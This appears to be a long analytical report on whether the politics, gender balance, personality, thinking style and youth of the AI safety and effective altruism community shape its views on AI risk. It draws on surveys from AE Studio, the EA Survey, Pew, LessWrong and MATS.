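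The study has weaknesses. Good articles may attract editors from both sides, so quality could be a cause of variety. The political scores are also rough, with a correlation of only 0.35 with editors' stated party among the 28 people who answered a survey and named one. And the grades measure how complete and well made an article is, not whether its judgments are correct. The most relevant result for AI safety is probably that political variety helped articles about politics much more than articles about science. It may therefore improve the community's thinking about governments more than its thinking about AI systems.

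### Do members share a political line?

The community is split between the left and libertarians, and its members' values also seem to differ, though they could still share one position on AI. AE Studio surveyed alignment researchers and effective altruists and scored them on three moral values: compassion (care and fairness), liberty (personal freedom, the right to wealth and resistance to government control) and traditionalism (loyalty, authority and social stability). Alignment researchers leaned slightly towards liberty and effective altruists slightly away from it. Effective altruists scored higher on compassion, and both groups scored low on traditionalism.

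AE Studio then trained a program to predict alignment researchers' opinions from their personality and values. The liberty score was the most useful predictor of support for "pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". If that finding is right, members disagree about the community's most contentious policy partly for political reasons, which is evidence against them having a single party line.

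The finding is tentative, however. The ranking measures how much a score helped the program's predictions, not whether people who valued liberty were for or against slowing down. One reader assumed they were against it. The sample was also small, and AE Studio tested many traits, so one would have ranked first even if none mattered. By the same method, self-control was the best predictor of enthusiasm for research on controlling AI, which looks more like a coincidence than an explanation.

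As the same reader pointed out, the survey question also combined a pause with a slowdown. It did not specify who would enforce either. More than 60% of alignment researchers agreed with it, but a libertarian might welcome a voluntary slowdown by companies and oppose one that governments impose. McLean's interviews, in which some experts wanted regulation and Belrose wanted more openly released models, suggest that experts do disagree about power in this way.

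### Concerns that get little attention

Members who disagree about liberty can still overlook the same things if none of them gives much weight to tradition. A social conservative might worry most about children who confide in chatbots instead of their parents, men without work to support a family, or machines replacing priests and teachers. A nationalist might worry most that a rival country will build the most powerful systems first. When the community's leaders ranked problems for the 2026 summit, they concentrated on takeover by AI or by people using it.

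Part of this is division of labour. A group that exists to prevent human extinction need not study family life, just as cancer researchers need not study road accidents. Omitting family life also does little to bias an estimate of extinction risk. National strength is different because it affects whether a remedy is worth adopting. Suppose an American pause would cut the chance of an AI takeover from 10% to 7% but raise the chance that a hostile government gains lasting dominance from 5% to 9%. Someone who considers foreign dominance half as bad as an AI takeover should support the pause, because the four-point increase in that risk counts as only two points of takeover risk, less than the three points removed. Someone who considers them equally bad should oppose it. If nearly everyone in a group holds the first view, they could mistake their preference for a technical conclusion.

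People outside the right raise some of these objections too. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruism is too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI, and that humanists should take the lead. Many religious conservatives would agree that people should not give up their place to machines, even if the machines were happy.

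### The charge that AI safety is a partisan project

In 2025 American officials began to attack AI safety as an obstacle to national success. Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that February that worrying about safety would not win the AI future. In October David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to shape regulation in its own interest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that managing AI's effects on society should be a matter of policy, not party politics.

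The attacks became more openly partisan in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee, resigned in a series of posts that drew 173 million views. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, report that a Pentagon account called for "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". Nolan and Forlini call the movement a textbook target for Trump, citing the EA Survey's finding that 70% of members lean left. The movement's political homogeneity has therefore become a liability, whether or not it has harmed members' judgment.

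Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, answered that the backlash was a coordinated campaign. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 tweets and traced much of the criticism to accounts linked to the White House, industry-funded political groups and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The attacks rose sharply just after Coxon's resignation, which fits either a coordinated campaign or ordinary people reacting to the news. Johnston also found critics with no known ties to the industry. Because Johnston selected accounts that were promoting the attacks, the analysis can't show how common such views were among other users.

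Johnston's list of nine "lines of attack" includes both calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" and arguing that existing liability law could replace new regulation. The liability argument is a serious policy position that a libertarian might hold in good faith. Classifying it as an attack resembles the environmental study's treatment of disagreement as denial.

The charge of partisanship is right about how most members vote, but that doesn't mean their politics made them afraid of AI. Johnston found a few left-wing commentators who dismissed the fears as industry hype, while Elon Musk, who campaigned for Trump in 2024, was among the technology leaders calling for ways to control the pace of AI development. The source of a group's money also doesn't determine whether its claims are true, and this applies equally to Johnston's targets and to the charities that fund AI safety.

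### Allies and colleagues

Some people worried about AI have tried to work with the right. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, leads the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for safeguards. In late 2025 two former congressmen, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson, started Public First to back candidates of both parties who support safeguards. In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, a LessWrong post, garrison (2026) argues that funders should support right-wing groups focused on AI risk. Many in the community fear that partisan allies would turn the other party against the cause. But garrison thinks this rarely happens to popular causes, citing right-wing users who insulted Senator Bernie Sanders but applauded his opposition to a brand of surveillance camera. A few such cases don't prove this, and American opinion on climate change became more partisan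 over decades in which many people supported action.

The right is also divided over AI. In *The AI Factions*, a guide to the groups trying to influence AI policy, Gage (2026) separates the "Tech Right", which opposes most regulation, from "MAGA Populists". In *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, Ehrett (2026) argues that technology companies have fared better than social conservatives in Trump's coalition. Adding Tech Right investors to a meeting on AI risk would probably lead to calls for less regulation, while adding social conservatives might well lead to calls for more.

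Campaigners recruit conservatives who already agree that AI is dangerous, so even a very successful alliance would do little to test that belief. To test it, the community would need conservative colleagues who review its research and help choose its questions. Duarte's team recommended adversarial collaborations, in which people who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand on what would count against each side. A libertarian, a national-security conservative and a supporter of licensing could do this for a proposed AI law by writing down how they expect it to affect accidents, competition and state power.

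## Do women see AI risk differently, and would more women change the community's views?

Women in the general public are somewhat warier of AI than men. Within effective altruism the pattern seems to reverse, with men giving slightly more priority to long-term dangers such as AI. Both gaps are small, so if women made up half of the AI safety community, its average estimate of the danger would probably move by a few percentage points at most, and it isn't clear in which direction.

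### How many women are there?

| Group | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruists (EA Survey 2024) | 68.8% | 26.3% |
| Effective altruists (AE Studio 2024) | about 60% | about 30% |
| LessWrong census 2024 | 81.3% | 11.7% |
| Alignment researchers (AE Studio 2024) | 84% | about 9% |

The remaining respondents were non-binary, described themselves in another way or did not say. AE Studio gave ratios of men to women (about two to one among effective altruists and almost nine to one among alignment researchers), so its figures for women are approximate. The LessWrong row uses gender identity. Only 8.4% of the census's respondents were female by sex at birth, and 14 of the 32 women were transgender.

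Women make up fewer than one in four AI professionals worldwide, according to Euronews' *Women are more sceptical of AI than men* (2026). The share of women in effective altruism is therefore about the same as in the AI industry, while the share in alignment research is less than half as large. But "AI professionals" is a broad category. Conference authors are a closer match for researchers, and a 2019 count by the Canadian company Element AI found that about 18% of authors at leading AI conferences were women. The share in alignment research is about half that. AE Studio's figure comes from a small sample in early 2024, and programmes that now advertise more widely may have drawn in more women since.

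Among effective altruists, the share of women rose from 22.5% in 2014 to 29.3% in 2022, then fell to 26.3% in 2024. Women make up a larger share of recent joiners than of people who joined long ago. Either the movement has become better at recruiting women, or women leave sooner than men. A single survey can't show which is happening, and the two problems would call for different remedies.

### How much warier are women in the public?

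Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) gives the answers of 5,119 American adults in February 2026.

| Answer | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| AI will affect society negatively over the next 20 years | 36% | 43% |
| AI will affect society positively over the next 20 years | 22% | 11% |
| AI will affect me negatively | 27% | 33% |
| AI is advancing too quickly | 58% | 68% |
| I have heard a lot about AI | 55% | 41% |

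Men and women differ more in how many expect AI to do good than in how many expect it to do harm. Men were twice as likely as women to expect AI to be good for society, but even among men, more expected harm than benefits. Differences in AI use explain little of this. In 2024 men were 11 points more likely than women to have used a chatbot. By 2026 the gap had shrunk to three points (50% against 47%), although more men used one every day. Pew Research Center also notes that surveys show a similar gap in views between male and female AI experts, so it is unlikely that women worry only because they know less.

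The political scientists Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues tried to explain the gap in a January 2026 paper in PNAS Nexus. They surveyed 3,049 Americans and Canadians, as Hedrih describes in *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds* (2026). Respondents rated from 0 to 10 whether the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits. Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38, according to NDTV's *Why women are more wary of artificial intelligence than men*. Women's average was therefore 11% higher, a difference of about half a point, and both averages were just below the middle of the scale. Some accounts misreported this as women being 11% more likely than men to think the risks outweigh the benefits.

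The researchers suspected that women are more averse to risk in general and have more to lose from AI at work. They measured risk aversion with a hypothetical choice between $1,000 for certain and a 50% chance of $2,000, according to Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men*. Both options are worth $1,000 on average, so the researchers classed people who chose the sure money as risk-averse. They used education and occupation as rough measures of exposure to AI at work. Risk aversion and exposure both helped to explain the gender gap, but exposure can't be the whole explanation, because women saw more risk than men whether AI was likely to complement their jobs or replace them (Fortune, 2026).

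The researchers also ran an experiment in which respondents read about a company adopting generative AI. They varied the probability that this would be good for its workforce overall. As the probability fell, women's support dropped more sharply than men's. When the job gains were certain, men and women supported the company about equally. Magistro concluded that the gap is about "aversion to uncertainty". Because the researchers set the probabilities, the experiment is better evidence of a cause than the survey answers. But it concerned jobs at one company, and its results may not apply to views about extinction risk.

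The data are also old. According to Caltech, the survey dates from November 2023 and its respondents came from an opt-in panel, so they were not a random sample of either country.

### Why do white men see less danger?

Women also rate many other hazards as more dangerous than men do. In 1994 James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz analysed a survey in which 1,512 Americans had rated 25 hazards, such as nuclear waste and pesticides. White men gave the lowest ratings, while women and non-white men differed much less from one another. This "white male effect", as the researchers called it, came mostly from about 30% of the white men, who rated the hazards as very low risks. These men were richer, better educated and more conservative than the rest of the sample, and trusted institutions more.

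Biology alone can't explain this pattern, since non-white men rated hazards much as women did. Ignorance doesn't explain it well either, because female physical scientists see more danger in nuclear technology than their male colleagues. Slovic and others suggested that white men see less risk because they have more control over hazardous technologies and benefit more from them. *Variability in Cross-Domain Risk Perception among Smallholder Farmers in Mali*, which reviews this literature, also mentions social roles, trust and worldview, and warns against assuming that people who see more risk must be more exposed to it. Dan Kahan and colleagues argued in 2007 that people judge risks in ways that protect their identity, so men who value hierarchy and individualism dismiss the dangers of guns or industry because their standing depends on those things.

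The gap also varies between countries. *RF-EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities* surveyed Germans and Greeks about radiation from mobile phones and similar devices. Women were more worried than men in both countries, but the gap was almost twice as large in Greece (0.35 standard deviations against 0.19). Nationality mattered much more than sex, with Greek men averaging 4.03 on a measure of worry and German women 2.68.

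Kahan's explanation doesn't easily apply to AI. In *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (2021), men saw less risk than women in driverless cars, medical diagnosis by AI, and AI generally. But conservatives saw more risk than liberals in driverless cars and AI diagnosis, whereas the white men who dismissed older hazards tended to be conservative.

This research weakens the argument of critics who say the community fears AI because most of its members are white men. White men usually rate hazards as less serious than other people do, so a group made up mostly of them should be less worried about AI. Critics could reply that the community fears only AI takeover and neglects other dangers that women notice more, but whether that is true depends on which dangers women worry about.

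### Do they fear the same thing?

*Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) recorded which risks of AI people named. Women made up 57.5% of those who named the erosion of creativity, 56.8% for mental health, 55.5% for terrorism and 54.0% for lost jobs, but only 45.8% for bias. If half of the sample was women, they were about 25% more likely than men to name terrorism and about 15% less likely to name bias. Women's greater worry therefore extends beyond everyday harms, which men also worry about.

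None of these surveys asked men and women how likely they think human extinction is. *The social anatomy of AI anxiety* comes closest. It scored 1,151 people on their fear of a "cybernetic revolt", and women averaged 3.10 and men 2.95. That gap is about 0.12 standard deviations, which means a randomly chosen woman would be more fearful than a randomly chosen man about 53% of the time. The study compared men and women on nine kinds of anxiety, so a gap this small could easily be due to chance. Men were slightly more anxious about AI taking jobs, the opposite of what the work by Borwein's team suggests.

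People can also agree on how likely a risk is but differ in how much they worry about it. In *Gender Effects in Young Road Users on Road Safety Attitudes*, about 2,650 young people said how likely they thought a road accident was and how concerned they were about one. Men and women gave similar estimates of the likelihood, but women were more concerned (by 0.42 standard deviations). If the same is true of AI, adding women to a group of forecasters would make the group more concerned without changing its estimate of the risk.

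### Why do effective altruist men favour longtermist causes more?

In the 2022 EA Survey, men leaned further than women towards longtermist causes, which include AI risk. Elsey and Moss measured this by subtracting each person's average rating of near-term causes, such as poverty and mental health, from their average rating of longtermist ones. Someone who cares a lot about poverty therefore gets a low score even if they are very worried about AI.

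This seems to account for much of the gap. In *EA Survey 2020*, Moss reports that women and non-binary members rated near-term causes higher than men did at every level of engagement, but that support for longtermist causes did not differ by sex among the more engaged members. In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, Pedersen and Moss report that men wanted to give longtermist causes only marginally more of the movement's resources than women did.

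Someone can worry more about AI than another person does and still want to spend a smaller share of a budget on it. Suppose a man rates his concern about AI at 5, about poverty at 4 and about climate change at 1, while a woman rates hers at 6, 6 and 4. If each divides a budget in proportion to concern, he gives AI 50% and she gives it 37.5%. Women who see more danger in most things, as Flynn's female respondents did, would answer the EA Survey in this way.

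Risk aversion may also contribute. Elsey and Moss found that men agreed more than others with supporting projects that have a small chance of a huge effect, and with being "roughly risk-neutral" even if that makes them more likely to achieve nothing. A cautious donor may prefer a charity that will certainly save 200 lives to one with a 1-in-1,000 chance of saving 300,000, even though the second saves 300 lives on average. The same caution could lead that donor to oppose a company that gambles on a powerful new AI system, so caution could make people both warier of AI and less willing to fund speculative work on making it safe.

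But cautious people also buy insurance, and spending to prevent the worst outcome for humanity looks a lot like insurance. A donor who wants to be sure of making a difference will favour the first charity, while one who wants to be sure of humanity's survival may favour AI safety. The EA Survey's statement about risk concerned only a person's own impact, so it doesn't measure how cautious respondents are about humanity's future.

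Selection could also explain why women in the movement differ from women outside it. Blogs such as Astral Codex Ten brought in proportionally more men than women, so the women who joined may have been less focused on AI at the start, whatever women in general think.

### What did AE Studio's female researchers think?

In AE Studio's 2024 survey of alignment researchers, women were slightly less likely than men to see alignment as a matter of controlling AI systems instead of coexisting with them. They were also more likely to think the field should draw on more disciplines, and slightly less likely to think researchers need a background in computer science, mathematics or engineering. AE Studio called these differences "meaningful" and recommended recruiting more women who are highly qualified.

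The survey included too few women to support that conclusion. Its sample of about 125 was almost nine to one male, which means roughly 12 women, so each woman's answer shifts the result for women by about eight percentage points. If six of the 12 agreed with a statement, the true share among female alignment researchers could be anywhere from 21% to 79%. A survey of this size could reliably detect only gaps of about 40 points or more between the sexes, and AE Studio described two of its three gaps as slight. The women may also have come from different disciplines, which could explain why they valued a wider range of disciplines.

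The differences AE Studio reported concern what alignment research is for and who should do it. They don't show that women expect catastrophe more or less than men do.

### What would change if half the members were women?

Let s be the share of women in a group. The average of any opinion, counting only men and women, is:

group average = men's average + s × (women's average − men's average)

If the share of women, s, rises and nobody's opinion changes, the average view moves by the rise in s multiplied by the gap between women's and men's average views. Alignment researchers would need a rise from roughly 10% to 50% to reach equal numbers, which would move their average by 0.4 times the gap. For effective altruists, who start at 26.3%, the multiplier is about 0.24. The table multiplies the gaps found in the public by 0.4.

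| Opinion | Gap (women minus men) | Shift if women rise from 10% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center) | 10 percentage points | 4 percentage points |
| AI will affect society negatively (Pew Research Center) | 7 percentage points | 2.8 percentage points |
| AI's risks outweigh its benefits, 0–10 (Borwein and colleagues) | 0.49 points | 0.20 points |
| Fear of a "cybernetic revolt" (*The social anatomy of AI anxiety*) | 0.15 points | 0.06 points |

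These shifts are small compared with existing disagreements. At the 2026 summit, for example, the middle half of the leaders' estimates spanned 36 points. Women's estimates would have to differ from men's by 25 points to move an average estimate by ten, and no survey suggests a gap that large.

More women would also add little to the spread of estimates, which reduces a group's error for a given average individual error, according to the diversity prediction theorem. If women's average were five points above men's and estimates within each sex had a standard deviation of 25 points, the variance of the whole group would be about 627 with 10% women and 631 with 50%, a rise of 0.6%.

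The calculation assumes that new female members would differ from male members in the same way that women and men in the general public do. That is doubtful, since people who choose to work on AI safety are mostly worried about AI already, so the gap among recruits could be close to zero. If the 2022 EA Survey is a better guide than the public polls, more women might slightly lower the priority the community gives to AI.

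Adding women might change which dangers a group studies, even if the group's average risk estimate stays the same. If teams of eight formed at random, 43% would include no women when women are 10% of the field, but only 0.4% would when women are half of it. A woman on the team might raise a subject that eight men would not have considered, such as sexual deepfakes or chatbots' effects on mental health. There is little evidence, however, that having women on a team improves its work overall.

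Recruiting more women would probably increase the field's talent more than it would change its views. If women were as common among AE Studio's alignment researchers as among authors at AI conferences, there would have been about 22 of them instead of 12, and about 30 if they were as common as in the AI industry. Unless women are much less interested in the work or less suited to it, the field is missing good researchers, whatever their views on extinction risk.

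## Do personality and thinking style predict views about AI?

Personality seems to be only weakly linked to views about AI, and surveys give conflicting results on how community members' personalities differ from other people's. The evidence for a difference in thinking style is better. Effective altruists enjoy difficult thinking more than comparable members of the public and make fewer mistakes on problems with a tempting wrong answer. Researchers have linked some habits of thought to better forecasts, but there is little evidence that these habits make people fear AI or make their fears more accurate.

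### The measures

Psychologists usually describe personality using five broad traits, the "Big Five". Researchers found them by having people rate themselves on thousands of descriptions and looking for ratings that rose and fell together. The table lists these traits and the other measures researchers have used to study the AI safety community.

| Measure | What people do | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
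| Big Five | Rate how well descriptions fit them | Openness to new ideas, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to negative emotions) |
| Moral foundations questionnaire | Rate moral statements | Values such as compassion, liberty and traditionalism |
| Need for cognition | Rate statements about thinking | Enjoyment of mental effort |
| Actively open-minded thinking | Rate statements about changing one's mind | Belief in revising views when the evidence goes against them |
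| Cognitive reflection test | Solve short problems | Resistance to a tempting wrong answer |
| Heuristics and biases tasks | Solve word problems | Avoidance of common errors in reasoning |

In the best-known question from the cognitive reflection test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

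Only the last two measures have right answers. On the others, people describe themselves, so members of a group that admires open-mindedness may score high on it without being more open-minded than other people.

### Are members unusually anxious?

In *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, AE Studio reports that alignment researchers and effective altruists both scored above the general population on neuroticism, openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, with the largest gap in neuroticism. Effective altruists were also more agreeable than the public, while alignment researchers were about average. AE Studio suggested that sensitivity to negative emotion may help draw people to these causes. A critic could go further and argue that the community's fear of AI mostly reflects its members' anxiety.

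The 2018 EA Survey suggests the opposite. About 1,500 effective altruists answered a short Big Five questionnaire, and Rethink Priorities compared them with people of the same age and sex. Male effective altruists were less neurotic than other men, by nearly 0.4 standard deviations among those in their twenties and thirties. Rethink Priorities also noted that AE Studio's "general population" seems to have consisted only of Brazilians, so some of the gaps AE Studio found may be differences between countries.

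The 2018 comparison is the more careful one, but its questionnaire had only two items per trait, and its comparison group came from an online study of music preferences. It also covered effective altruists in general, not alignment researchers.

AE Studio's result for conscientiousness has another problem, because people who finish a long survey like theirs are probably more conscientious than people who don't. One reader started it but gave up, finding it long and full of compulsory questions that didn't interest them.

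AE Studio also measured general optimism and found a cluster of extremely optimistic people among the leaders of alignment organisations, so people can evidently make a career of preventing catastrophe without having a pessimistic temperament.

### Who finds effective altruism appealing?

A team of psychologists ran ten studies to find out what makes people sympathetic to effective altruism, and identified two separate traits. Expansive altruism is a willingness to spend one's own time or money on strangers, however distant. Effectiveness-focus is a willingness to choose whatever does the most good, even over a cause one cares about more. Among Americans the team recruited online, the correlation between the two was only 0.23.

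Of 534 Americans, 14% averaged at least 5 out of 7 on both scales, compared with 81% of 226 effective altruists. Men made up 73% of the high-scoring Americans but 54% of all 534, mainly because men scored higher on effectiveness-focus. A movement that attracted men and women with both traits at the same rate would therefore still be mostly male.

The team also found that longtermist effective altruists scored higher than those who put global poverty first, averaging 5.9 against 5.3 on expansive altruism and 6.2 against 5.8 on effectiveness-focus. One of the six statements on the expansive altruism scale gives great weight to the welfare of people in the very distant future, which longtermists would naturally accept. This explains part of the expansive altruism gap but probably not all of it, since the two groups would have to differ by 3.6 points on that statement alone to produce the whole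 gap. The effective altruists took the test after joining, so membership may also have raised their scores.

Effective altruists also differ from the public in thinking style. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared 119 effective altruists with 176 demographically similar members of the public and 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger. The effective altruists had a higher need for cognition than the public and did better on the cognitive reflection test and the heuristics and biases tasks. They were worse at identifying emotions in written statements, but their empathic concern scores did not differ significantly.

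The organ donors were also unusually generous to strangers, but they did worse than the public on the cognitive reflection test. Unusual altruism therefore doesn't require reflective thinking, though reflective thinking may be part of what attracts some altruists to this movement.

Law and colleagues found no difference in actively open-minded thinking between effective altruists and other people. An international study with 536 participants found higher scores among members of Giving What We Can, who pledge to give part of their income to charity. The two studies recruited different kinds of effective altruist, so it is unclear whether the movement as a whole is more open-minded than the public.

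### How well do traits predict views on AI?

AE Studio trained a random forest to predict alignment researchers' opinions from their traits. This type of model builds many decision trees, each of which sorts people by a series of cut-offs, such as whether their liberty score is above a certain level. It then predicts each person's answer by taking the most common result among the trees.

AE Studio reported that the guesses were "significantly above chance level", but in a sample of about 125, that doesn't require much accuracy. Respondents chose among five answers, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, so random guessing would be right about 25 times. A program could beat chance at the usual 5% threshold with 33 correct guesses and still be wrong about nearly three-quarters of the researchers. If AE Studio had grouped the answers into agreement and disagreement, 73 correct guesses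 (58%) would have been enough. The company published its code and the anonymised answers in a repository called *alignment survey dashboard*, so other researchers can check the accuracy and how much it depends on a few respondents.

AE Studio reported that researchers who more often preferred a small payment now to a larger one later were keener on theoretical alignment research. The correlation was 0.19, but a sample of this size can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.25 or stronger. If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least as strong as 0.19 would appear by chance about 3% of the time. AE Studio compared many traits with many opinions, and about one in 30 unrelated pairs would show a correlation that strong.

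The 2018 EA Survey was large enough to detect correlations of about 0.07, but Rethink Priorities found only small associations between personality and the causes people favoured. Effective altruists who said they tried to see things from other people's point of view leaned slightly towards near-term causes. One analyst considered the lack of stronger links an important finding because some people expect personality to strongly influence priorities. However, a survey of effective altruists may understate the influence of traits that nearly all of them share, such as a taste for abstract thinking.

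Studies of the public avoid that problem. Cornelia Sindermann and colleagues reported in 2022 that more neurotic people feared AI more, in both Germany and China. Their fear scale includes the statement that AI will destroy humankind. Astrid Schepman and Paul Rodway found that introverts had more positive attitudes to AI and that people who distrusted companies had more negative ones.

Such links are too weak to explain a large difference between groups. Suppose neuroticism and fear of AI correlated at 0.2, and members were 0.4 standard deviations more neurotic than the public. That difference would make members only 0.08 standard deviations more fearful, so a randomly chosen member would be more fearful than a randomly chosen outsider about 52% of the time. If the 2018 figures for men are right, neuroticism would make members slightly less fearful than the public.

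### High test scores, ordinary mistakes

Only 66 of the 279 respondents to the 2024 LessWrong census reported an IQ. They averaged 137, roughly the top 1% of the population. If everyone who skipped the question had an IQ of 110, the average for all respondents would be about 117. Respondents are probably well above average, but the census can't show by how much.

Its organiser also tested respondents' judgment with a question about how many interconnected rail stations there are in Tokyo. On average, they gave a 19.7% chance that their answer was within 10% of the truth, so about 47 of the 240 should have been that close, but none were. The reference answer was 882, and the median guess was 200. The organiser admitted that the question was ambiguous, and one question is a poor test of calibration, or how well people's confidence matches their accuracy. The answers are still a good example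 of correlated error, since most people guessed far too low.

The organiser then scored 80 people's answers to half a dozen questions from the previous census, such as whether OpenAI would release GPT-5 by the end of 2024. Their average score was 0.213, where 0 is perfect and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. People who had read nearly all of the Sequences got 0.212. People who had been in the community for more than five years did slightly better, at 0.202, but the organiser did not trust such a small difference.

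Half of the 2024 respondents estimated the chances of two political events separately, and the other half estimated the chance that both would happen. The average estimate was 25.9% for both events happening and 23.1% for the less likely event alone. Two events together can't be more likely than either alone, so this looks like a common mistake in reasoning about probability. But different people gave the two estimates, and a gap this small could easily be due to chance.

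The answers to four other questions could be checked against each other. Respondents said what a monthly LessWrong subscription was worth to them, what they would pay for five extra IQ points, how much IQ they would give up to keep using AI chatbots, and how LessWrong compared in value with chatbots. Combining the last three answers gives a second price for LessWrong, which should match the first. The median respondent's two prices differed by a factor of 33. Some of the mismatch is reasonable, because a fifth extra IQ point may be worth less than the first. Regular attendees of LessWrong meetups were no more consistent than other respondents, with a median factor of 42.

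These tests are rough, and the organiser had no comparison group from outside the community. They provide little evidence that reading about reasoning, or meeting others who read about it, greatly improves people's judgment on unfamiliar questions.

### Autism and ADHD

*Doing EA Better* called the typical effective altruist neurodivergent but cited no measurements. Astral Codex Ten's survey could provide some, at least for the blog's readers, because it asks about both ADHD and worry about AI. If 10% of the 5,500 people in the public data had ADHD, researchers could reliably detect a gap of about six percentage points between the shares of people with and without ADHD who were worried.

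People in a community that recruits from computing would probably have more autistic traits than the public in any case. In 2015 Emily Ruzich and colleagues analysed nearly half a million people's answers to a questionnaire on autistic traits, and found that those working in science, technology, engineering and mathematics averaged 21.9 out of 50, compared with 18.9 for people in other jobs.

Autistic traits might also affect judgment. In a small 2008 experiment, Benedetto De Martino and colleagues found that autistic adults were less influenced than others by whether a gamble was described in terms of gains or losses. That may help them judge some risks more consistently, but the experiment doesn't show whether autistic people see more or less danger in AI.

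### A shared bias or better judgment?

The best argument that members' habits of thought are an advantage comes from research on forecasting. Uriel Haran, Ilana Ritov and Barbara Mellers found in 2013 that people who scored high on actively open-minded thinking gathered more information before making an estimate and were more accurate. Tetlock and Gardner wrote in *Superforecasting* that commitment to updating one's beliefs and to self-improvement predicted who would become a superforecaster about three times as well as intelligence did.

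Members' advantage is clearest on need for cognition and the cognitive reflection test, while the evidence on open-mindedness is mixed. Good reasoning skills can also help people defend what they already believe. Dan Kahan and colleagues gave Americans a table of results and asked what it showed. People who were good with numbers read the table more accurately when it was about a skin cream, but when it was about gun control, they did much better than others mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. Someone who enjoys long arguments may similarly be very good at finding flaws in the case against AI risk.

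Members could be better judges individually and still do worse as a group. Suppose fifty skilled people make errors with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, because they think alike. The expected squared error of their average is about 0.51. For fifty less skilled people with an error variance of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.1, it is about 0.18. Nobody knows the real correlation for judgments about AI risk, but the example shows why the critics could be right even if members have high test scores.

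Researchers could test both possibilities on people outside the community. They could measure the thinking styles of a representative sample, give everyone the same arguments for and against AI risk, and ask them to estimate the risk before and after. If people with a high need for cognition became more worried than others, thinking style would explain part of the community's view. The researchers could also compare the accuracy of participants' short-term forecasts about AI to find out whether those people were judging well or merely responding to a certain kind of argument.

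## Does being young and early in a career change views about AI?

The AI safety community is young, but that probably explains little of its fear of AI. AI researchers with long careers and many citations make about the same forecasts as newcomers, and older Americans have been warier of AI than younger ones. Inexperience may have more effect on what members know about governments and other institutions.

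### How young are they?

The median age of respondents to the EA Survey rose from 25 in 2014 to 31 in 2024. It would have risen by ten years if the same people had answered both times, so newcomers have kept the movement fairly young. People who got involved recently did so at about 28 on average, compared with about 25 for early members. More than half of the 2024 respondents worked full time, and 23% were students.

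The median age on LessWrong in 2024 was also 31. The alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed were younger, with most under 30. Only about 40% of them had been involved in their field for two years or more, compared with about 65% of the effective altruists it surveyed.

The MATS fellowship has supported over 500 researchers since late 2021, and about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, according to MATS (2026). MATS reported that 48% of its winter 2023–24 fellows were still studying for a degree and 10% had a PhD. Another 21% said they might otherwise have spent that winter working at a technology company outside alignment. Among the alumni who answered the survey in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 20% had a PhD.

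MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives the highest level of education of everyone who completed an application. The table compares the first and last two of its five cohorts.

| | First cohort | Fourth cohort | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed applications | 1,184 | 1,296 | 2,210 |
| Bachelor's | 44% | 35% | 35% |
| Master's | 32% | 36% | 32% |
| Doctoral | 20% | 28% | 8% |

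MATS concluded that applicants were slowly becoming less qualified on paper, but by its own figures they became more qualified over the first four cohorts. The summer 2026 figures add up to only 75%. If everyone in the missing quarter had a doctorate, the doctoral share would be 33%, so the apparent fall to 8% may just be due to missing data.

### How inexperience could mislead

Someone who was 31 in 2024 was born around 1993, after the slump in AI research that followed the overconfident promises of the 1980s. They may expect rapid progress to continue because they have seen nothing else in their career. Older researchers remember forecasts that failed. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. But Simon was in his late forties and already eminent, so experience doesn't prevent such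 forecasts. Past failures also misled researchers who had watched neural networks disappoint for decades and reasonably expected that to continue.

There is better evidence that newcomers know little about institutions. In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety, who reported that many technically strong candidates did not understand how governments work, such as which agencies exist or how officials make policy. Much of this knowledge comes only from working in government. Few of the interviews concerned policy jobs, so the sample is small. Not knowing how governments work could bias estimates of AI risk in either direction, because someone who has never worked for a regulator may assume that officials will miss every warning or that they will act as soon as somebody explains the problem.

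Young people also have more to gain from a new field. Around 10% of MATS alumni have helped found an AI safety organisation or research team, an opportunity that people in their twenties rarely get in an established science. Young people in AI safety would lose some of their standing if the danger turned out to be small, whereas senior scientists usually have a reputation in another subject. The financial incentive is less clear, because a young engineer who mainly wanted money could work on making AI more capable.

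Newcomers may also hesitate to contradict the people who pay them. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* describes Coefficient Giving as the largest funder of AI safety work. MATS Research says it could not run its next programmes without donations from Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy.

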